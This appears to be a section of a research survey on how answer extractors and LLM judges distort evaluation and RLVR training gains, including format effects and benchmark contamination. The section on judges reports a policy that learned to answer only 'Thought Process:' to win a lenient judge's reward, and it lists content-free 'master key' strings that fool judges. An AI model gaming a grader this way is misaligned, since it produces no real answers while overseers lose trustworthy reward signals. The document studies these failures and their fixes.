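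The table compares each of two extractors with these readings. One uses 18 search patterns, such as "Answer: A" and "correct answer is A". The other is xFinder-Llama, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers. The figures are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance. A value of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Prompt | Search patterns | xFinder-Llama | Annotators with each other |
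|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Gives worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Has no format instruction | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Asks for reasoning first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

Both extractors are almost as reliable as a person when the prompt fixes the format. Their agreement with people drops most when the model reasons before answering, as most current models do. People still agree with one another on those responses, so the answers are usually clear enough for a person to find, but the extractors find them less reliably.

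The search patterns mostly fail by finding no answer, which lowers scores. A stricter prompt would help, but on science and mathematics questions the models scored about 2.5 points lower with a format instruction than without one, as measured by xFinder. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between an answer that is easy to extract and one that is more likely to be correct.

xFinder errs in the opposite direction, by choosing an option where the annotators saw no valid answer. To test this, Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses that argued for several options at once. xFinder-Llama marked only 10.9% of them as having no valid answer. It did even worse, at 1.9%, on responses whose conclusion contradicted their reasoning, though the standard there is debatable. If a response argues for Europe and ends "Answer: B. Africa", many graders would simply take B as its answer.

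The researchers also wrote responses that didn't settle on any option. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, xFinder-Llama still chose an option 67.6% of the time for one such wording, and its choice was correct in 82.3% of those cases. The extractor was apparently solving the question itself. Like LLM judges, it can credit a model with an answer the model never gave.

### French commas and Bengali digits

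Extraction can also produce patterns that look like findings about the models. MGSM is a benchmark of 250 grade-school problems from GSM8K in English and ten other languages. On the original version, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, although there is plenty of French training data. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found similar gaps for other strong models and traced them to faulty translations and the extractor.

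The extractor, which is widely used and comes from the data-science site Kaggle, deletes commas and treats full stops as decimal points. This works for English, but a French response may contain "2.000" for two thousand, which the extractor converts to 2, or "2,5" for two and a half, which it converts to 25. Peter and colleagues replaced the rule with one that takes the last number in the response and handles these separators more flexibly. They also corrected the translations and tested the two changes separately.

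| Model and language | Original | New extractor only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |

Extraction accounted for 10 of the 17.6 points by which GPT-5's French score trailed its English score. Google's Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali digits, and converting them to the digits used in English was the main reason its score nearly doubled. In Swahili, however, all of the improvement for GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B came from the corrected questions, not the new extractor.

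The extraction result is more reliable than the translation result because changing the extractor doesn't involve selecting questions that models got wrong. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong, and retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. By design, this procedure tends to raise scores, even when the corrections are justified. Both results undermine earlier conclusions about language gaps on MGSM, but harder benchmarks could still reveal real gaps.

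### When a fallback takes the wrong number

The new MGSM extractor takes the last number anywhere in the response. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that it's easy to construct cases where this is the wrong number. Every looser rule finds correct answers that a strict rule misses, but also picks up numbers that aren't answers.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an evaluation of a Qwen3 model on GSM8K that limited each response to 512 tokens. The model used them all on its thinking phase, so the text stopped before the boxed answer. The extractor found no box, fell back on a looser search and took an intermediate number from the unfinished reasoning, which made the model look broken. Verma then switched thinking off, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and accepted only boxed answers. The trained model scored 90.5% and the model it started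 from 89.5%, a difference of two responses out of 200, which Verma regards as noise.

Verma changed three settings at once, so the scores don't show how much the fallback contributed. The fallback probably didn't lower the score at all, because it runs only when the strict rule finds no boxed answer, and those responses would have scored 0 under a strict rule too. The token limit caused the low score, but the last-number fallback hid this by keeping the extraction rate (the share of outputs in which the extractor finds any answer) close to 100%. Under a strict rule, responses without a box would have counted as missing answers instead of wrong ones, which would have pointed towards the token limit.

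A fallback can also raise a score undeservedly, and the risk depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose 20% of responses to four-option questions stop early and the fallback takes a random option letter from each. About a quarter of those letters will be correct, which adds about 5 points. On AIME, a random number would almost never match the correct answer.

Loose rules do more damage when they replace a strict rule than when they back it up. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) concerns prompts that show a model several candidate answers and ask it for a final one. If the model mentions a candidate answer of 50 and then concludes that the answer is 42, an extractor that takes the first valid answer can return 50. This can cause a correct response to be graded as wrong, or the reverse.

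Verma recommends code that returns an answer only if the response contains exactly one box, and that treats everything else as unparseable instead of guessing. Verma argues that guessing encourages a model in training to produce text that merely resembles an answer. But a strict rule works only if the model follows the format. Verma's rule would reject a response that boxes the same correct answer twice, and it would miss every answer that the brevity-trained Qwen3 models wrote only on an "Answer:" line.

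One compromise is to try several rules in order and record which one supplied each answer. The second extractor in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* does this: it looks for the last box, then an answer tag, then the words "final answer:", and takes the last line if it finds none of these. Responses that reach the token limit tend to be handled by the last-line rule, so an evaluator can count them separately from responses in which the model stated an answer.

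## How much of a reported training gain is a change of answer format?

A training gain is the difference between a model's scores before and after training. If training changes where the model writes its answers, an extractor may miss more of them in one set of outputs than in the other. The difference then includes answers the model was already giving. For this reason, the brevity-trained Qwen3 model gained 66 points under one grader and lost 3 under another.

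The question matters more for RLVR because developers cite its gains as evidence of better reasoning. They also treat gains over the base models on subjects outside mathematics as a sign that the improvement transfers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of such gains comes from answer format alone.

### Splitting a gain in two

One of Lyu's examples is a question about a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A model from the public SimpleRL-Zoo collection, trained from the base model with RLVR, ends with the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes finds just the second.

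The question comes from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science benchmark. On 500 of its questions, the trained model scores 30.6 points higher than the base model when the box-only extractor is used. Lyu calls this the reported gain, whether or not anyone has published it. Lyu then scores the same outputs with a second extractor, which applies the same rules to both models and accepts an answer in a box or in the text. With this fixed extractor, the gain is 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points are the format gain, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

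In general, if acc(model, extractor) is a model's accuracy according to an extractor:

reported gain = acc(trained, public extractor) − acc(base, public extractor)

fixed-extractor gain = acc(trained, fixed extractor) − acc(base, fixed extractor)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

Lyu copied the public extractors from published evaluation or training code and wrote the fixed extractor. The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is" or "Answer:", then alone on a line, and finally after "option" or "choice". If it finds nothing, it counts the response as wrong rather than leaving it out, because skipping hard questions would raise the measured accuracy.

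These rules still miss some answers. In the ARC-Challenge example, the fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. An extractor from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math project, which also searches the text for letters, found the correct letter in 43 of the 56. In most of these, the model had written its chosen option on a separate line. With this extractor, the base model scores 87.0% instead of 78.4%, and the gain shrinks to 1.0 point. The real gain in this example is therefore probably below 9.8 points, and the format share is probably above 68%.

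### The result for four pairs of models

Lyu looked for released models that were trained directly from a named base model through RLVR, with no supervised training in between. In four pairs of base and trained models, all with about 7 billion parameters, the trained model showed a clear gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, measured with the fixed extractor. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the base model in two of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are the base models in the other two. All the trained models come from one research group.

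Each model answered 500 questions from each of ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The models answered under two prompts, one asking for a single letter in a box and one with no added format request. Lyu scored the outputs with four public extractors. Two read only the last box, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor usually tries the box before the text, and one from OpenAI's simple-evals looks for a line beginning "Answer:".

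Each comparison consists of one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one extractor. Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons that had a clearly positive reported gain and in which the fixed extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's outputs, at rates no more than 20 percentage points apart. The pooled format share is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, so a comparison with a tiny reported gain can't dominate it.

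The reported gain averaged 22.5 points and the fixed-extractor gain averaged 4.0, so the format share is 82% (95% interval: 77% to 87%). The table shows how the share changes under other choices.

| What changes | Format share |
|---|---|
| Nothing (main result) | 82% |
| Only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Only the prompt with no added format request | 86% |
| All comparisons with a non-zero reported gain | 75% |
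| LLM readers instead of the fixed extractor | 77% |
| Only the Qwen2.5-Math extractor | 56% |
| One pair on MMLU, with a prompt from a pilot study | 31% |
| A 32B pair with a different training method | 2.1% |

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor's rules, so the LLM readers serve as a check on it. Two Claude models each read 2,720 responses without being shown the reference answer or which model had written the response, and a third settled their disagreements. When the fixed extractor had found a letter, the readers gave the same one 98.6% of the time. They also often found an answer where it had found none, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models (52%) than for the base models (39%). The fixed extractor therefore slightly understates the improvement from training, although the sample is too small to show a real difference between 77% and 82%. No person has checked the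 responses, and three models from one developer may make the same mistakes.

### From the sentence into the box

The format gain arises because training changed where the models put their answers. Among multiple-choice outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' and 58.3% of the trained models' contained a box. The token limit doesn't explain this difference, which was wider (34.7% against 81.9%) on questions where neither model reached the limit. Nearly all the base models' unboxed answers followed "the answer is" or "Answer:", where a person would find them immediately.

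On MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers. Training had little room to increase boxing, so the box-only extractors gave nearly the same gains as the fixed one. The base models had apparently already learned to box mathematics answers, and training extended this format to other subjects.

The gain also depends on where an extractor searches for the answer, as expected if this explanation is right. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, the four public extractors give gains of 30.6, 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points. The negative figure comes from the simple-evals extractor, which needs an "Answer:" line that neither prompt requested. Across all of Lyu's combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt, the highest and lowest gains for the same outputs differ by a median of 15 points.

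### Limits of the 82%

The main result mostly describes extractors that look for a boxed answer first. They account for 97.6% of the pooled reported gain, and Lyu chose to apply them to these benchmarks. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor also falls back on letters in the text, so it misses fewer of the base models' answers and its format share is only 56%. The result also depends heavily on Qwen models, since the three Qwen pairs contribute 98.5% of the pooled gain.

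The larger pair consists of Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, a different reinforcement learning method. Before generating the pair's outputs, Lyu declared that if the format share was below 40%, the finding would apply only to models of 7B and smaller. The share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. With a prompt to box its answer, the 32B base model already did so in 99.2% of its outputs, so training had little room to improve the format. In the two comparisons with that prompt, the gain was 6.4 points with the public extractors and 5.8 with the fixed extractor.

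When the prompt doesn't request a box, the extractors agree partly by coincidence. One box-only extractor could read at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. Its gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points came from those few boxed answers but were close to the 10.4 to 12.8 points that the fixed extractor found by reading most of the outputs. A low format share therefore doesn't prove that a public extractor measured the answers well. The pair also differs from the others in its training method and developer, so it can't show that size explains the different result.

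It is also unclear whether stating a readable answer at all should count as format, as the pilot study shows. The study used one of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pairs and replaced the model's usual system message with a request for a boxed letter. The reported gain was 18.0 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 12.4, so Lyu's method attributes 31% of the reported gain to format. But the base model stated a readable answer in only 54.8% of its outputs, compared with 75.8% for the trained model, and those answers were about equally accurate (55.8% and 56.7% correct). If the base model had stated answers as often as the trained one, with its own accuracy unchanged, the fixed-extractor gain would have been less than one point. Most of the 12.4 points therefore came from stating an answer more often, which Lyu's method doesn't count as format.

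Lyu also didn't decompose any published gain. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%. On outputs Lyu generated with the box prompt, the fixed extractor gives 53.6% before training and 57.4% after. The two scores after training are almost the same, but those before training differ by 15.6 points, as one would expect if the published evaluation had missed many of the base model's answers. Other explanations are possible, because the SimpleRL-Zoo evaluation used a different prompt, more random sampling and a script that also reads letters in the text. Rescoring the original outputs would be the only way to tell which explanation is right.

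The problem could affect many other publications. Lyu surveyed 18 releases and found 17 sets of results on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. At least 13 of these relied on extracting answers from generated text. The releases weren't a systematic sample, and Lyu doesn't report how large any format gain in them is.

### Under-read baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) raised the same suspicion in an essay based on published figures. According to Lyu, they compared the base-model accuracies in seven reinforcement learning papers with official figures for the same models, and found that most of the papers reported lower accuracies. They named answer format and parsing among the causes and asked researchers to release individual outputs. If a paper understates the baseline, the reported gain is too large even when the score after training is correct.

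A low baseline can have other causes, however. A developer's official figure may come from a better prompt or more favourable sampling, in which case the base model really does answer worse in the paper's set-up. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500 dropped sharply when the prompt used the official chat template, a set of markers that divides a conversation into turns. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. A better extractor wouldn't recover the lost accuracy, because the template changes what the model writes.

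### Strict and lenient scores in new training runs

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained models themselves and scored them in two ways. Their prompt asked for the answer after four hash signs. The strict scorer accepted only a number in that position. The lenient scorer used that number if there was one and otherwise took the last number in the response. Two people also judged a sample of the responses.

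| Model, tested on GSM8K | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Estimate from human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +64.3 | +4.6 | +2.1 to +4.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +31.3 | +5.2 | +2.4 to +9.8 |

The Qwen model's strict score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, but its lenient score was already about 71% before training. The ranges in the last column come from responses whose answers the annotators couldn't settle. The sample was small, and with sampling error included, the human estimates are consistent with no gain. They still show that the strict gains overstate the gains in correct answers. For the Qwen model, the difference is at least 34 points across the 95% interval.

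The answer convention explains why these format effects on GSM8K are large when Lyu found that format hardly matters for mathematics. When Chang and colleagues requested and rewarded boxes instead of hash signs, the Qwen model's strict gain fell from 69.1 points to 6.9, presumably because the model already boxed its mathematical answers. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points with either convention because it followed neither well before training. Rewarding correct answers without requiring the hash signs also cut the Qwen model's average strict gain, from 62.7 points to 7.3.

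Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same change inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training mostly strengthened features connected with arithmetic operators, LaTeX markers and breaks between steps. When the researchers added these features to the base model's activity, without training it, its strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The share of its responses that used the required answer wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, while lenient accuracy changed only modestly.

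Longer training did improve the answers. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so the model no longer lost any credit because of the wrapper. About 86% of the change in the strengthened features had happened in the first 50 steps, but the answers improved more slowly. The gain measured after a short run can therefore be mostly a change of format, even if a longer run would improve the model's mathematics.

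Even a real improvement in answers may not mean that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong on its single most probable attempt and the trained model got right. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 random attempts. Training made correct solutions more likely, which is useful, but the base model could already produce them.

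Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, applied a similar split to self-correction, where a model revises its answer without any training. They compared the answers to each question before and after revision:

total change = content change + answers recovered − answers lost

The content change covers questions where the extractor could read both the initial and the revised answer. A recovered answer is a correct revision of an unreadable initial answer, and a lost answer is a correct initial answer with an unreadable revision. In the 12 test conditions where at least 5% of initial answers were unreadable, the format effects were larger than the content changes. Changing the prompt made revision appear helpful instead of harmful, while the content change stayed small.

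By this method, most of the 12.4-point gain in Lyu's pilot would probably count as format, because it came from unreadable responses becoming readable. Neither method detects whether the model had settled on an answer it didn't write down. Chen and colleagues tested this partly by making models state an answer based on reasoning they had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change, so format accounted for most of the gap but not necessarily all.

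### Rewards for a box alone

If models can raise their scores by learning a format, a reward for format alone should produce a gain. Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding every response that contained a boxed expression, whether or not the answer was correct. Lyu reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half of the gain from rewarding correct answers. In another experiment, with a single training problem, a format reward recovered most of the gain.

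The format reward result doesn't show that half of the gain from RLVR is format gain, because training on that reward produced a new model that may also have reasoned differently. Measuring the format gain would require scoring the old and new outputs with a fixed extractor. Under Lyu's prompts, the base models already boxed nearly all their readable answers on MATH-500, so a box-only extractor missed few of them.

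Shao and colleagues found that random rewards also improved Qwen models, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Rewarding common wrong answers helped too. These spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correct reasoning, did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Random rewards don't favour boxed answers, so learning whatever format earns rewards can't alone explain the gains from random rewards.

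### Did the model remember the problems?

Wu and colleagues proposed that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's training data and that spurious rewards helped the model recall the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. A preference for boxed answers can't explain how Qwen reproduced the missing text of the MATH-500 problems, so this is strong evidence of contamination.

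The researchers then generated random arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged it. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards. The arithmetic results are less decisive evidence for this than the results on truncated problems. If the base model already boxed its answers to the arithmetic problems, training couldn't improve the format, so random rewards would bring no benefit under the format explanation either.

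*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of recall in a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. During training, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 fell while that of the full text rose, which suggests that the model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the problems. Llama and another model, OLMo, showed no such divergence. The researchers could also raise or lower the Qwen model's performance on contaminated problems by scaling the activity of certain neurons.

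However, some of the examples Yan and colleagues selected may reflect only a change of format. For the tests of internal activity, they treated a question as leaked if the model's answer was marked wrong before training and right afterwards. A question would also meet that definition if the answer was already correct and training only moved it to a place the grader could read. They also suggest that format may explain a small gain on the uncontaminated LiveMathBench, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

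Scoring the same outputs with two extractors separates the effect of format from that of contamination more cleanly. Extractors process remembered and reasoned answers in the same way, so memory can't explain why two extractors give different gains on the same text. Contamination could still have contributed to the 4.0 points that remained under Lyu's fixed extractor. The format effect also appears outside Qwen. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points under Chang and colleagues' strict scorer and only 5 under the lenient one.

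The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different parts of the evidence. Format accounts for most of the multiple-choice gains in Lyu's four pairs. Contamination better explains Qwen's unusual response to spurious rewards on MATH-500, although the experiments don't show how much of the 13.8-point gain came from recall, from the box or from adapting to the prompt.

### Is a clear answer a skill worth measuring?

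A defender of the reported gains could reply that stating an answer clearly is useful. A program that uses a model's answers needs to find them in a fixed place, and a person gets little from a response that never reaches a conclusion. This argument fits Lyu's pilot well, because the base model often stated no answer that the extractor could read. Lyu's method already credits the trained model for that improvement.

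This argument works less well for most of the format gain in the main result. A reader can already understand "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" without a box. Format's share of the gain was highest, at 86%, under the prompt that added no request for a box, which means that much of the gain didn't come from following an instruction in the question. Moving the letter into a box may help a particular program, but it isn't evidence that training on mathematics improved the model's knowledge of other subjects.

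Training on one format can weaken a model's ability to follow another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to write them after four hash signs instead. Before training, 95.45% of responses had an answer there. After training, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. Almost all the responses that didn't follow the requested format used a box, and the pattern was the same with two rewordings of the request.

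Training doesn't always cause this loss. Models trained to use hash signs still boxed their answers on request at least 99.55% of the time, and OLMo-2 showed almost no conflict between two other formats, JSON and XML. But in the four runs that got worse, the model had learned to box its answers even when the user asked for another format.

A model can also use the requested format but put the wrong answer in it. When Chang and colleagues tested a model trained with the hash-sign format on MATH-500, 67 of its 500 responses had the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. In one, the model worked out −50 but wrote 50 after the hash signs.

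Much of the formatting skill is also available without training. Before Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained, adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between its lenient and strict scores from 59.7 points to 13.2.

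## When do graders accept responses that contain no correct answer?

Format gains arise mostly because a grader misses correct answers in a model's earlier outputs. Graders also make the opposite error and accept responses that contain a wrong answer or no answer. Rule-based checkers do this occasionally. For example, one accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. LLM judges have much higher measured rates of this error, and some accept a response that consists of a single colon.

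### A model that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the flaw when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B through RLVR on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved much further from its starting point than in a normal run.

After training, the researchers gave the model 5,000 new questions. For 94.26% of them, its entire response was "Thought Process:". For another 3.00%, it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the rest were variations on the second phrase. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct, even though the model had stopped answering the questions.

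One run can't show how often training ends this way. That also depends on whether the policy ever writes such phrases. But the run gave the researchers a reason to test the judges directly.

### Ten responses without content

Zhao and colleagues chose ten fixed strings, which they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

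They submitted each string as the response to every question in five test sets. Three are mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 questions), MATH (5,000) and AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 (933). The other two are Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions from many fields) and NaturalReasoning (5,000 open-ended questions taken from it). Each judge saw the question, the string and the reference answer. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

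The table shows each judge's average false positive rate over the 50 combinations of string and test set, and its highest rate for a single combination. The last column shows each judge's agreement with people in a separate test on ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
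| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

The general-purpose models accepted these strings even though their instructions were to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, two models fine-tuned for grading, also accepted such strings.

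Judges differ in which content-free strings they accept, and a judge that rejects one may accept another. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on MATH with a blank space, while GPT-4o and o1 did worst on GSM8K with "Let's solve this problem step by step." General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME questions but "Solution" for only 0.1%.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers studies up to September 2026, still cite the figures for GPT-4o and o1. Tests of how judges grade agents' work, described below, suggest that the best judges of 2026 are less lenient than GPT-4o, but those tests didn't use content-free strings.

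### Why validation missed the fault

People usually validate an automatic grader by grading the same responses themselves and measuring the agreement. Zhao and colleagues did this with 500 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 from each test set. Five of the researchers graded every response, and their majority decision became the standard. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with this standard was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90 and higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's 0.80. Yet the 72B model accepted content-free strings about five times as often as the 7B model. Qwen2.5-72B also graded 94.3% of responses correctly on VerifyBench, a public benchmark for graders.

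These results are compatible because they concern different responses. The 500 responses were real attempts, written for a prompt that asked for a thought process and a final answer. Testing the judge on them measured how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but not what it does when a response contains no answer.

A bigger sample of ordinary responses would hardly help. If one response in 1,000 is content-free, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Even if the judge accepts every such response, its agreement with people falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Training can then make such responses common, as in the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

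Testing graders only with content-free strings would also be a mistake. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 0.5B model accepted the fewest of these strings, but its agreement with people was 0.10, so it was almost useless as a grader.

### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Larger judges don't reliably have lower false positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate is lowest at 0.5B parameters, much higher at 1.5B and 3B, low again at 7B and 14B, and higher again at 32B and 72B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and reply YES because their own answer matches the reference, without properly considering the response. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally. The extraction model that Molfese and colleagues tested seems to have done something similar when it chose the correct option for responses that didn't give a final choice.

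If this explanation is right, a judge that isn't given the question should accept far fewer empty responses. To test this, the researchers gave two Qwen judges only the response and the reference answer. The table shows the false positive rates, averaged over the ten strings.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
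| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The rates for mathematics fell almost to zero, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning, where it had no question to solve, so the explanation can't be complete.

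In another experiment, judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Each judge did this five times, and the majority verdict counted. Each table cell shows the average false positive rate for a single immediate verdict, then the rate with reasoning and voting.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% | 51.4% → 5.3% | 62.3% → 34.5% |
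| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 15.2% → 23.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 66.2% → 43.4% | 76.6% → 66.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% | 55.0% → 30.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% |

Reasoning and voting made graders less likely to accept responses with no correct answer in some settings, but much more likely in others. They cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for such responses on Multi-subject RLVR by nine tenths, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject.

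The mathematics results also fit their explanation. With reasoning, all four judges accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems, less often on MATH and least often on AIME. A judge that works through the problem would behave this way, because it can solve an easy problem and confirm the reference answer, but often can't solve a hard one. Without reasoning, the two Llama judges had not shown this order. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the experiment introduced reasoning and voting together. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed the opposite pattern under the standard prompt, accepting 4.7% of empty responses on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME.

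Voting can only correct errors that differ from one vote to the next. Five answers from the same judge, sampled with little randomness, will often repeat the same error. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt seems to be the better fix for mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for that use. However, they tried it on only two models from one family, and the smaller one still accepted "Solution" for 22.2% of MATH questions. They report only false positives for this prompt, so it isn't clear how many correct answers the judge would reject without the question. For open-ended questions, the judge often needs to see the question. For example, "The largest planet" and "Jupiter"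 are equivalent answers to some questions but not to "What does this sentence describe?"

Removing the question can make a judge more accurate overall. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) predicted that this would lower a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes it had to distinguish, by at least 0.10. Balanced accuracy instead rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The effect probably varies with the task, so a developer would need to measure the judge's error rate on each class before adopting a prompt without the question.

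### Training on truncated solutions

The other fix is to train the judge to reject openings that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions from an existing collection of 160,000 graded responses. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new step-by-step solution to each, and the researchers kept only the first sentence, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", followed by what the numbers refer to. They labelled all 20,000 openings incorrect, added them to the original collection and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the result.

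The 7B version had an average false positive rate of 0.1% on the ten strings and a worst case of 2.9%. For the 32B version, the average was 0.8% and the worst case was 5.4%. None of the ten strings appeared among the added fragments, so the models hadn't memorised the test. The 7B version's agreement with people was 0.90, so ordinary grading didn't suffer noticeably.

Most of the improvement came before the truncated solutions were added, from ordinary grading examples, the new prompt or both. Another group had already fine-tuned the same 7B model on the original 160,000 responses, and that judge's false positive rate averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. The general-purpose 7B model had averaged 12.6% under a different prompt. The truncated solutions mainly removed the remaining weak points, such as an 11% false positive rate for a lone colon on NaturalReasoning.

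The test strings also resemble the training fragments, since six of the ten are headings or openings. The researchers note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the result, might also mislead a judge, but they leave this to future work. Gupta and Joshi add that only offline evidence supports the repair. The researchers didn't train a policy against the repaired judge, so the results don't show whether that judge would have prevented the collapse that started the investigation.

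### Partial answers and several answers at once

An empty response is wrong, but whether an incomplete or undecided one counts as correct depends on the grading rules. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, the judge, to accept a response that expresses uncertainty if it includes the correct answer, but to reject one that gives conflicting answers. The judge also had to reject incomplete answers, such as "Malia" when the reference is "Malia and Sasha", and numbers had to be correct to the last significant figure.

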